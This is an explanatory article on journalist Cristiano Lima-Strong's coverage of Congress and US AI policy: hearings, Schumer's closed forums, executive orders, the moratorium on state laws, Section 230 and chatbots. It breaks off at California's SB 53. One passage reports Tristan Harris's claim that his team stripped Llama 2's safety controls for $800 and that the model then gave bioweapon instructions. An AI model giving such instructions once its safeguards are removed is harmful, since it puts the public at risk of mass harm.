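# Cristiano Lima-Strong's reporting on Congress and US AI policy

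## Lima-Strong's career and how a Washington technology reporter works

Cristiano Lima-Strong is a journalist who covers how American lawmakers and regulators deal with technology companies. He wrote technology newsletters at Politico and The Washington Post, then moved in 2025 to Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication about technology and democracy. His stories on artificial intelligence cover Congress's attempts to write rules, the White House's plans, the laws states passed in the meantime, and lobbying by companies and advocacy groups. His earlier stories carry the byline Cristiano Lima, so a search under only one name will miss some of his work.

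### From Politico to Tech Policy Press

Lima-Strong covered general political news before technology. He joined Politico in 2016 as a senior web producer, according to his Politico staff biography, *Cristiano Lima*. He ran social media accounts and prepared stories for the site, then covered the White House and Congress for the breaking news desk. In May 2018 Politico gave him the technology newsletter of Politico Pro, its subscription service. In the staff announcement, reprinted in *Politico taps Lima to write tech newsletter* (Roush, 2018), Politico promised coverage of everything from Facebook's privacy troubles to fights at the Federal Communications Commission. The announcement also listed his earlier work for Al Jazeera, for local television and radio in Pennsylvania, and as a researcher for Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media.

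Lima-Strong wrote that newsletter, Morning Tech, for almost three years. In April 2021 he started a new Politico beat on content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions about which posts to remove or demote. Roush (2021), in *Politico's Lima to cover content moderation and social media*, reported that the beat included hateful content, misinformation, algorithms and digital advertising.

He did not stay on it long. The Washington Post hired him to anchor the Technology 202, its daily newsletter on tech policy. The hiring notice, reprinted by the trade site Talking Biz News, gave a start date of July 26, evidently in 2021. Talking Biz News reported that Will Oremus, another Post technology reporter, later became co-writer. The paper also hired a researcher, David DiMolfetta, to work on the Technology 202 and the Post's cybersecurity newsletter, according to Ahmed's *DiMolfetta joins WaPo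 for its cyber and tech newsletters*. An issue can therefore be attributed to Lima-Strong only if it carries his byline. The Post eventually renamed the newsletter Tech Brief. SXSW's *Cristiano Lima-Strong*, a speaker biography for the 2024 festival, still used the old name, which suggests that the change came in 2024 or close to it.

Tech Policy Press hired Lima-Strong as associate editor in February 2025, as Roush (2025) reported in *Washington Post's Lima-Strong joining Tech Policy Press*. He later became a senior editor, but the date of that promotion is uncertain. His author biography calls him an associate editor under stories from June and September 2025 and a senior editor under one from October, but websites often update such biographies after publication.

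It is unclear whether Lima-Strong is still a senior editor at Tech Policy Press. The staff list in the publication's *Who we are* did not include him in the late summer or fall of 2026. The list must postdate August 26, 2026, because it includes Solana Larsen, whose appointment the publication's chief executive announced that day in *Solana Larsen Named Managing Editor of Tech Policy Press* (Hendrix, 2026). The announcement did not mention Lima-Strong.

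### What a daily newsletter is for

A Washington policy newsletter serves congressional aides, agency officials, lobbyists, company lawyers and other reporters, who have to act on what it contains. When the Technology 202 launched, its editor, Rachel Van Dongen, said in a statement carried by Talking Biz News that it would be a daily resource for decoding the clash between policymakers and the technology industry. It would combine interviews with decision makers and the day's best technology policy stories from the Post and elsewhere. The readership grew well beyond specialists. Talking Biz News reported that the newsletter passed 100,000 subscribers while Lima-Strong was writing it.

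A March 2026 issue of a similar newsletter shows the form. AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) opened with an exclusive statement from Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who said she was committed to developing a federal AI standard. The writer then named the aides likely to negotiate for each side, counted the votes a bill would need, and went on to a chip-smuggling case and a court ruling. Most people have no use for the name of a senator's policy director, but a lobbyist might pay for a subscription just to get it. Representative Ted Lieu, whom the writer listed among the Democrats who would matter in any deal, posted the newsletter on his official House website.

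This kind of reporting depends on access, but sources can use that access for their own purposes. When a senator gives one reporter an exclusive statement, it is news, but it is also a negotiating move aimed at other people who read the newsletter. Lima-Strong addressed this openly by pointing out that Cantwell had endorsed none of the White House's specific provisions.

The other limit is that some of this reporting dates quickly. Benton Institute's *Cristiano Lima-Strong*, a page of summaries, lists several of his pieces from late 2024, on what a Republican sweep of Congress would mean for tech policy, what Trump's win meant for Silicon Valley, and which three congressional races to watch. Forecasts like these are useful for a week or a month. After that, they mostly serve as a record of which questions seemed open at the time. In the interview that marked the 100,000th subscriber, apparently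 in 2022, Lima-Strong named three fronts to watch, which were antitrust law, President Biden's new enforcers, and the harms of social media. AI was not on that list. By late 2024, it was part of the next Congress's unfinished business, along with privacy and social media. His beat already had committees, trade groups and stalled bills when AI became part of it.

Lima-Strong could write at greater length at Tech Policy Press. For *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025), he reported from Sacramento, searched Meta's public library of political ads, read state lobbying filings, obtained private letters and interviewed the sponsors of two competing bills. *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025), an explainer published that June, goes through more than a dozen state laws one at a time. He also led podcast discussions,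 including *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Readers can understand the longer pieces without having followed the previous day's news, which is rarely true of newsletter items. The site labels its pieces as news, analysis or perspective, and outside contributors argue their positions in the perspective pieces.

### Who pays for Tech Policy Press

Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press in 2020 and at first paid for most of it themselves, with small donations from individuals. It has a small staff, according to a job notice on the Global Investigative Journalism Network's page *Tech Policy Press*, and more than 2,000 outside writers, according to CPDP's *Ramsha Jahangir*, a conference biography of the publication's deputy editor. Its stated purpose is to advance "a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", which is not how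 most newspapers would describe theirs. That purpose is relevant to reading its coverage, although it does not by itself imply support for one AI bill over another.

Foundations now provide much of Tech Policy Press's money. It names Reset.tech, the MacArthur Foundation, the Knight Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network as grantmakers for 2025, along with a donation from the search company DuckDuckGo. The MacArthur Foundation's *Tech Policy Press* lists grants for general operations of $300,000 over two years from 2024 and $600,000 over three years from 2026. DuckDuckGo gave $50,000 in 2024, according to El CLIP's *BTIL Disclaimer*, which lists the funding of partner newsrooms in a journalism project. DuckDuckGo competes with Google, so it has a commercial interest in how governments treat large platforms. Tech Policy Press states that donors have no say in its editorial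 decisions.

Of Tech Policy Press's funders, the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, needs the most attention because it also funds groups that appear in Lima-Strong's stories. In the September 2025 report on California's bills, he quoted one such group, the Tech Oversight Project, and disclosed that Omidyar money supported both it and Tech Policy Press. The same story carries a note that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism helped pay for the reporting. The June explainer relied heavily on another advocacy group with Omidyar funding, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Lima-Strong named that group's funders but did not mention Tech Policy Press's own link to Omidyar. This may not have been a lapse, because Tech Policy Press had one Omidyar grant in 2022, for research on encrypted messaging, and another in 2025 that may have come after June.

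### How a bill becomes law, and the ways around

Readers need some knowledge of congressional procedure to follow much of the reporting. A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and it goes to a committee, which can hold hearings, rewrite the text and send the bill to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee. If both chambers pass the same text, the president can sign or veto it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

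The Senate is usually the obstacle. Its rules let senators debate a bill indefinitely (the filibuster), and ending debate ordinarily takes 60 of the 100 votes. A bill with 55 supporters can therefore fail without the Senate ever voting on whether to pass it. In March 2026, AI & Tech Brief reported that a national AI standard would need only a simple majority in the House, but that Senate Republicans would need the support of at least seven Democrats.

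The fight over AI law has largely been about *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state one, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. In June 2026, for example, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a draft that would allow the federal government to preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

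Supporters of preemption who lack 60 votes in the Senate can try *reconciliation*, a procedure for budget bills that limits debate and so needs only a simple majority. The *Byrd Rule* keeps provisions that are "extraneous" to the budget out of these bills. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a reconciliation bill. A ban on enforcing state regulations has little obvious connection to the budget, and Senate Republicans rewrote it so that states enforcing their AI laws would lose federal broadband money. Lima-Strong explained that the tie to federal spending could help the provision survive the Byrd Rule. But the provision lost political support. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

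Another way around is the *must-pass bill*, which Congress can hardly abandon, so members try to attach other measures to it. The annual defense policy bill is the usual example. Late in 2025 the White House and the technology industry pressed for preemption language in that bill, and Axios counted its exclusion as the administration's second major defeat of the year on the issue. On December 11, President Trump then signed an executive order that directs the Justice Department and other agencies to act against state AI laws, as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) explained to their law firm's clients in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. An executive order instructs the government's own agencies and cannot do everything that an act of Congress can.

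Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what others post on them, comes up throughout Lima-Strong's work on platforms. If a customer posts a false and damaging claim about a restaurant on a review site, the restaurant can sue the customer, but Section 230 will generally protect the site. Reporters who cover content moderation deal with the law constantly because it affects what anyone can force a platform to do.

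### Three kinds of evidence

Lima-Strong's stories rest on different sorts of material, and a reader can conclude different things from each.

Some stories rest on public proceedings and official documents, such as hearings, votes, published plans and signed laws. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) centers on a veto message. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had rejected a bill to restrict children's access to AI companions, chatbots designed to hold a continuing, personal relationship with the user. Newsom wrote that the bill might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors, and Lima-Strong noted that industry groups had made similar criticisms. The message is excellent evidence of what Newsom did and the reason he gave, but much weaker evidence that lobbying caused the veto, since a governor can agree with an industry without yielding to it.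 The closed forums that senators held on AI in 2023 are even harder to report on because the public could not watch.

Others rest on *readings of legal text* and concern what a law or bill would do. The June 2025 explainer reported ratings by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the moratorium. The group thought the moratorium would "likely" block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, would possibly block a Texas privacy law, and was unlikely to block California's rules for its own agencies' use of AI. Lima-Strong presented these as the group's findings and warned that legal experts saw considerable uncertainty. A careful reading can show what the provision might have covered, but only a court could have settled the question, and none ruled on it because the Senate removed the provision.

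The remaining stories draw on spending records and interviews, often together with letters not meant for publication. Lima-Strong found in California filings that two industry groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, had each reported nearly $200,000 in lobbying in the first half of 2025. Those totals covered many bills, so they don't show what either group spent on any one of them. Interviews can fill such gaps, but they require trusting the source. Two people who spoke anonymously told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on late amendments to the rival companion bill, which Newsom later signed. The claim would be fairly weak by itself, but the bill's sponsor, State Senator Steve Padilla, said on the record that he had been working "very collaboratively" with the governor's office.

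## Reports on hearings, closed forums and White House plans

Reporting on hearings is the easiest to check because hearings happen in public. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first testified before Congress on May 16, 2023. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript, *Transcript*, the same day and told readers to confirm quotations against the video. Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus covered the hearing for The Washington Post in *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause ‘harm to the world’*. Lima-Strong shared the byline on this and the other 2023 Post stories discussed below, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences are his.

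Altman asked the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology for a new federal agency to set AI standards, tests of whether a model could start acting on its own, and audits by independent experts. He sidestepped proposals to make companies disclose their training data, and would not promise Senator Marsha Blackburn to keep artists' copyrighted work out of OpenAI's. Senator Josh Hawley, the panel's top Republican, warned that the industry might capture a new agency. Another witness, the New York University professor emeritus Gary Marcus, was the harshest critic, saying OpenAI had drifted from its mission and was now beholden to its investor Microsoft.

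Most of that is in the transcript. The reporters mainly added what happened around the hearing. About 60 lawmakers had dinner with Altman the night before, and he met privately with House leaders from both parties afterward. An anonymous attendee said that at the dinner Altman had ChatGPT write a speech for one congressman about naming a post office after another congressman. The reporters took the friendly hearing as a sign that Altman's efforts to charm lawmakers had worked. That is plausible, but they did not report whether the subcommittee's members attended the dinner. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, gave a different reason for his warmth, saying that Altman, unlike other technology executives, was willing to commit to specific action.

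Public records also let readers compare a witness's statements over time. On May 8, 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should set AI standards, he said he didn't think the industry needed that, though it could help. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a notable shift from two years earlier. His report introduces a transcript of the hearing, so readers can judge for themselves. He advises checking the official audio before quoting it, which is sensible because the transcript contains at least one error, giving the name of the witness Michael Intrator as "Michael and Trader".

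OpenAI's public position has since changed again. In September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted to work with Congress on national AI safety regulation, according to Semafor.

### The AI Insight Forums

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators held from September to December 2023. Schumer argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for a technology moving this fast (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). He wanted experts to talk to one another and look for consensus "while senators and our staffs and others just listen" (VentureBeat, *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*). Only Schumer and his three co-hosts could ask questions in the first forum's morning session, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for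 AI forum*.

Zakrzewski, Lima and DiMolfetta (2023) covered that first forum, held on September 13. The Press Herald reprinted their story in full but without their names. Reporters could question executives on the way in and out, but the organizers kept them out of most of the session. The story therefore combines Schumer's summary, participants' recollections, prepared remarks and anonymous accounts, which are not equally reliable.

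When Schumer asked whether the government should intervene in AI, all of the more than 20 guests raised their hands, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The reporters gave no source for this, but many people in the room could have contradicted it if it were wrong. Raising their hands also didn't commit the guests to much. They disagreed about whether Congress should create a new regulator, and Schumer made clear that a legislative framework was months away.

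The story's most striking exchange is less well supported. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and a critic of social media companies, told the room that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safety controls from Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. He said the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Two unnamed people said Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such information on the internet. Meta declined to comment. Readers can confirm from Zuckerberg's prepared remarks that he defended open-source AI in general, but they must rely on the Post and its two sources for his reply to Harris.

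Prepared statements are the nearest thing to an official record of the forums. Senator Chuck Schumer's office published his opening remarks "as prepared for delivery", and its *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* collected the participants' statements for one of the later meetings. These documents show what people planned to say, but not who interrupted, who backed down, or what a senator seemed to find persuasive.

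People inside and outside the Senate complained about the secrecy. "The people of Massachusetts did not send me here not to ask questions," Senator Elizabeth Warren told reporters. AI ethicists objected that early guest lists had no women, civil rights leaders or AI researchers. The organizers argued that closing the forums would let people speak more candidly and make senators grandstand less. Some participants thought it worked. Harris left the first forum hopeful, and Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh, told Fortune (2023) that the senators' questions were strong and well informed.

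The guest list did change before the first meeting. The Post was first to report that Schumer had invited several advocates and scientists, including Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO labor federation. But the complaint about balance persisted. Miller counted 13 people from labor unions among the 127 who attended the first seven forums. The ninth, on national security, included two civil society groups and one union, but most participants were from technology and defense companies. Attendance among senators also seems to have fallen. Schumer said more than two-thirds of the Senate came to the first forum, whereas Miller listed only two senators besides the hosts at the eighth and five at the ninth. This weakens the case for the format, because senators who don't attend get little benefit from a candid private discussion.

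The lack of a transcript also makes it hard to know how much the participants agreed. Just before the seventh forum, Senator Todd Young, one of the hosts, said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little disagreement he had heard. At that forum, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA called for a federal right in a person's voice and likeness, while the Motion Picture Association wanted free-speech protections added before it would support a bill to create one. Capps said he had noticed contention only among the panelists. His account may be consistent with Young's, since Young was describing the earlier forums and perhaps thinking mainly of fellow senators.

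At the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, Schumer gave each of 17 participants thirty seconds to state the probability that advanced AI would end in disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the people with money at stake. That would be an interesting finding, but here too no one can check it. Russell had also taken a side in the debate, having signed a petition that March for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

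### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, before the forums ended. Lima and Zakrzewski (2023) reported on it that day, and IBJ's *Biden signs AI executive order, the most expansive regulatory attempt yet* carries the full story without their byline. Biden required companies building the most advanced systems to test them for dangerous behavior, a practice called red teaming, and to give the government the results before release. He imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law usually reserved for emergencies. He also told agencies to develop standards for labeling AI-generated content and to ease immigration for skilled workers.

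The most useful parts of the story came from interviews and briefings, since anyone can read an executive order once it is published. Biden said he would make companies prove that their most powerful systems were safe before allowing their use. A senior administration official anonymously told reporters that the threshold was so high that the testing rules probably would not cover any system then on the market. Both statements can be true, because the official described the rules as aimed at the next generation of models. But someone who heard only the speech would have badly overestimated the immediate effect. The official's anonymity is less of a worry than usual, because the official was playing down the administration's own achievement.

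Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was also cautious. He thought it unclear how deeply the order would affect private companies, because it concentrated on federal agencies and narrow national security matters. The reporters also used a draft of the order to explain how agencies would have to manage risks in the AI they bought and monitor it afterward, but the signed text is now the better source for those details.

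The week before Biden signed the order, Schumer told a Post event that "the only real answer is legislative". He was proved right fairly quickly, as the order lasted less than fifteen months. Fortune's *What the Trump presidency means for the tech industry so far* (2025) reported that President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### The bills and the Senate AI roadmap

No freely available story with Lima-Strong's byline seems to be mainly about the federal AI bills of 2023 and 2024, but his stories on other subjects mention them. The report on Altman's hearing described the Real Political Ads Act, in which four Democrats proposed a disclaimer on political ads that used AI-generated images or video. The forum story mentioned a bipartisan bill from the day before against the use of generative AI in elections.

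In the 2025 hearing transcript, Senator Maria Cantwell recalled that the Commerce Committee had approved seven bills the year before, including one on AI standards that she had written with Young, and that they "got stuck in the lame duck", the session after the November election. She blamed her Republican counterpart, Ted Cruz, who she said had not been ready to negotiate. Lima-Strong left this out of his list of key moments. At the same hearing, Cruz promised a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox" meant to remove barriers to adopting AI. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Congress had passed only one major AI bill since ChatGPT's release, and that Cruz had shepherded it.

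The forums' main product was the Senate AI roadmap, which Schumer, Young and their two co-hosts published in May 2024. A Lima-Strong story on it is also hard to find. Digital Arizona News' *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead* is an unofficial copy of the Post's coverage. It quotes both sides at length, but it has no byline, so it can't count as his work.

The senators called for $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense, a national data privacy law, transparency requirements and protection against discriminatory uses of AI, according to Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda Calling for $32 Billion* (2024). They did not write a bill. Schumer said the Senate would leave the drafting to its committees instead of pursuing one large package (Sprunt, 2024).

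Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that technology companies liked the road map's light approach to regulation and its funding, while civil society groups thought it failed to address AI's harms. Evan Greer, director of the advocacy group Fight for the Future, called it "pathetic". Nik Marda of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, noted that the word "bias" appeared in it as often as "space debris". A word count is a poor measure of a policy document, though, and the senators did include discrimination among their concerns. The stronger complaint was that they had left the hard questions to others. They did not mention open-source models, which had divided the first forum, and they referred most copyright questions to reports from government agencies.

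Young defended the lack of detail. "Where vagueness was required to come to an agreement, we embrace vagueness," he told reporters. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had taken part in the forums, replied that this amounted to accepting the status quo. Tony Samp, the founding director of the Senate's AI working group, and Reggie Babin, Schumer's former chief counsel, also praised the roadmap. The Post disclosed that both had gone on to lobby for clients with an interest in AI policy. Shuler called the roadmap an "important start".

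The disagreement was about whether a vague agreement would lead to legislation or replace it. Six months later there were still no significant new laws. This supports the critics' view of the result but perhaps not their remedy, because the roadmap's two Republican authors might not have supported a more specific version.

### Trump's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its own plan on July 23, 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Unpacking Trump’s AI Action Plan*, went through the 28 pages by subject. The White House proposed to:

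- find and eliminate federal regulations that might slow AI, and have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reconsider investigations and orders that burden AI companies;
- speed up the government's own use of AI, above all in the Defense Department;
- exempt data centers from some environmental reviews and offer federal land for building them;
- sell allied countries complete packages of American chips, models and software, while tightening controls on exports of chipmaking technology.

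The plan also advised agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when handing out money, which Lima-Strong called a soft moratorium on state AI laws.

Lima-Strong wrote that the plan deepened the administration's split with Biden's focus on AI safety. That is a fair description of priorities, but the break was not complete. He reported that the White House also wanted the United States to lead in evaluating the national security risks of AI models. Both presidents used federal purchasing to influence AI, although Biden wanted agencies to manage risks to people's rights and safety, while Trump told them to buy only "unbiased" AI.

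The White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks, a voluntary guide published under Biden in 2023. Lima-Strong reported that a review of the document found no explicit mention of misinformation or climate change, though the framework did call for decisions by a "diverse team" and included some references to AI's environmental impact. The comparison is useful because readers can easily check it by searching the two documents.

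Unlike the Post stories, this one quotes no outsiders, only the plan, the executive orders and Trump's speech at a summit hosted by venture capitalists. Lima-Strong was making his own predictions when he wrote that the proposals were sure to provoke digital rights groups and that states and agencies might end up in hundreds of skirmishes.

He updated the story on July 24 to cover three executive orders that Trump had issued alongside the plan, on "woke" AI in government, permits for data centers, and AI exports. The update changed the substance of the story because the orders directed agencies to act, while the plan mostly made recommendations. Lima-Strong noted that the order on "woke" AI included little about how anyone would judge neutrality and left that to later guidance. A note at the top gives the date of the update but doesn't mark the passages that changed, so readers can't reliably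 tell from the current text what he knew on the first day.

### The forecasts of November 2024

Just after the 2024 election, Lima-Strong wrote two articles about what Republican control would mean. The full text of The Washington Post's *What a GOP Sweep of Congress Would Mean for Tech Policy* (2024) is available in a reprint that credits only the newspaper, but the Benton Institute lists the article under his name. Several of its forecasts come from people he interviewed, most of them from conservative policy circles.

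On AI, he expected Senate Republicans to make their own changes to Schumer's plans and noted that Trump intended to repeal Biden's order. Trump had already promised the repeal, so it is little evidence of anyone's foresight. Joel Thayer, president of the nonprofit Digital Progress Institute, made a riskier prediction, that Republicans would push "pro-market" proposals centered on China. The Commerce hearing and the Action Plan both fit that description closely.

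The section on "censorship" was less successful as a forecast. Lima-Strong expected the subject to be a priority but thought it unclear what Republicans would do about it in Congress. On AI, the White House responded with the order on what agencies may buy. On children's safety, Evan Swarztrauber, a former Republican adviser, said that more attempts at legislation were all but guaranteed. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for a Hawley bill to ban minors from using AI companions, the Miami Herald reported. Swarztrauber had also suggested that unified government might make it easier to get something done. The committee vote is weak evidence for that. The article's suggestion that Republicans might get their first major chance to pass a privacy law is too guarded to score.

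Only the opening summary of the second article is free to read, in Benton Institute's *What Trump's win means for Silicon Valley*. Lima-Strong wrote that a second term could bring more deregulation but also more attacks on companies that had crossed Trump, and that his alliances could blur the line between Silicon Valley and its regulators. The Action Plan brought the deregulation. However, Lima-Strong noted in July 2025 that the FTC was pressing ahead with several large lawsuits against technology companies, so the industry's friendship with the White House had not given it general immunity.

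Events in 2026 cast doubt on the "pro-market" forecast. The evidence comes from other reporters, as Lima-Strong's byline is hard to find on that year's stories about the White House or about federal bills other than preemption. In June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary government review, with benchmarks for their hacking abilities, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, called that month's measures an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight of frontier AI (the most capable systems). Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported that the bipartisan draft bill Obernolte and Trahan released that month would preempt state laws. The bill would also require incident reporting, disclosure when AI was a substantial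 factor in mass layoffs, and independent safety audits, which Altman had asked senators for three years earlier.

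## Explanations of platform law, state AI laws and federal preemption

Lima-Strong often has to explain what a law or bill would do before any court has interpreted it, so he relies on people who know the text well. Many of them want it read a particular way.

### Section 230 and chatbots

Section 230 covers what a site's users post, but a chatbot's answers are harder to classify because no user wrote them. In March 2023 The Washington Post's technology newsletter, which Lima-Strong then anchored, reported the views of the two men who wrote the law, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman from California.

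*This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026) quotes Cox's reply to the Post. He said that a service loses its immunity if it helped to create the content, so "Section 230 will not be a defense" when someone challenges ChatGPT's output as illegal. Wyden took the same view, according to Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*.

That is good evidence of what the authors think, but judges decide what the law means, and they start from its text. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains how they might interpret it. Many courts ask whether a service "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. In a housing discrimination case against Roommates.com, a federal appeals court gave the site immunity for its open text box, where users described the roommate they wanted,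 but not for search tools it had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

Lawyers can use this test to argue either side of a case about a chatbot. A chatbot sometimes invents a claim that appears nowhere in its training data, and then it is hard to name anyone but the company as the source. But it also responds to a user's prompt by predicting likely words from text that other people wrote, and two trial courts had protected search engines' automatic suggestions on roughly that reasoning. The Congressional Research Service expected the answer to vary with the product and the legal claim.

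The question was still open in 2026, though Cox's side had gained some support. In March a federal court in California ruled in *Bouck v. Meta* that a lawsuit over ads made with Meta's generative AI tools could go forward. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter wrote that if other courts agree, Section 230 may no longer protect platforms from liability for such ads. But as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) pointed out, the court was deciding only whether to dismiss the case, so it assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and its ruling does not bind other courts. The case also concerns advertising rather than conversation.

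Character.AI, which makes AI companions, did not invoke Section 230 when a mother sued it over her 14-year-old son's suicide, according to a researcher who worked on the case against it. He told Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that the company probably recognized that the defense was invalid. But the company may have had other reasons for not using it, and at least one law firm, Crowell & Moring, argues the opposite about the defense in *The pipe not the posts*.

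Congress could settle the matter but has not. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to deny generative AI Section 230 protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Brown thinks a blanket exclusion would be a mistake, partly because a user may deliberately get around a company's reasonable safeguards.

In March 2026 Lima-Strong covered a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the thirtieth anniversary of Section 230. He reported that senators from both parties largely rejected repealing the law, including Cruz, who had once called for repeal, but showed little sign of agreeing on any smaller change. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, testified and warned them not to repeat with AI what he saw as the mistake of Section 230. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill of the same month, however, would end Section 230, according to Biometric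 Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

### Bedoya on banning teenagers from social media

Some states have tried to deal with the harms of social media by keeping young users off the platforms. In an interview on February 12, 2024, Lima-Strong asked Alvaro Bedoya, then a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, about this approach. The transcript is State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya* (2024).

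Florida and Utah were among the states either banning teenagers up to a certain age or requiring their parents' consent. Bedoya said this was "absolutely not" right. He thought teenagers would find a way around such laws, and he had a hard time seeing how the laws would survive a First Amendment challenge. He added that he was not a First Amendment expert, so his second reason should count for less than it might from a commissioner.

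Bedoya's bluntness is notable because he was careful elsewhere. He would not discuss the agency's case against Meta over children's data, and he took no position on the Kids Online Safety Act, saying he had not read the latest drafts. He also supported some regulation. He favored a ban on targeted advertising to children and praised a settlement that made the company behind the game Fortnite give young players the strictest privacy settings by default. He did not support a ban on social media, even though he suggested that officials writing best practices should ask for evidence that it is safe rather than evidence that it is harmful, a view that could easily lead someone to support one.

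He also described how the FTC had applied an old law to AI. The agency had used its general power over unfair business practices to bring a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition it said wrongly flagged as suspected shoplifters a disproportionate number of women and people of color. Bedoya told companies to expect similar cases if their algorithms caused substantial injury. Whether general laws like this are enough became a central question in the fight over state AI laws.

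### Which laws the moratorium would have blocked

The ratings Lima-Strong reported in June 2025 came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed the moratorium. The table gives the group's reasoning for one law at each rating.

| Rating | Law | Main requirement | The group's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and users of high-risk AI must take care to prevent discrimination | It regulates AI directly, by making developers liable |
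| Possible | Texas HB 4 | Companies must let consumers opt out of profiling, among other privacy rights | Profiling may involve AI that the moratorium covered |
| Unlikely | California SB 896 | State agencies must follow rules when they use generative AI | The House text covered only AI "entered into interstate commerce" |

The "possible" category is the most contentious. Most of the laws in it are about something other than AI in general, such as New York's limits on addictive social media feeds for children or Tennessee's ban on unauthorized deepfakes of a person. The group included them because the moratorium's wording might be broad enough to reach any law that involves an algorithm. An opponent of the moratorium has a motive to read the wording broadly, since every threatened law makes the moratorium look worse, though the broad reading may still be correct.

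Supporters read the same provision more narrowly, saying it would have left general consumer protection and civil rights laws in place. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) later asked Congress for a similar measure that would temporarily override certain state laws "specific to" AI.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Colorado's law is specific to AI, so it would have been blocked on either reading. On the supporters' reading, a person rejected for a job by biased software could still have sued under ordinary civil rights law, much as the FTC had used general law against Rite Aid. But Colorado would have lost its requirement that companies prevent the harm in advance.

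The readings differ on mixed cases. Illinois HB 3773, for example, amends the state's general human rights law to forbid discriminatory uses of AI in hiring, so it could be considered either a civil rights law or an AI law. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the moratorium would likely block it, but a supporter of the moratorium could reasonably have answered that it was the kind of law that would survive. Lima-Strong mentioned the moratorium's exemptions but did not explain them, which is the main gap in an otherwise useful article.

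There was also a dispute about whether to call this preemption. Center for American Progress (2025), another opponent, distinguished a moratorium, which temporarily pauses state authority, from preemption, which replaces state law with federal law. Lima-Strong used "preempt" for both. The distinction matters because the 2025 proposal would have required states to stop enforcing their rules without providing federal rules to replace them.

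### California's SB 53

States kept passing laws after the Senate removed the moratorium. The most important was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) traces it to SB 1047, a stricter bill from the previous year. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills.

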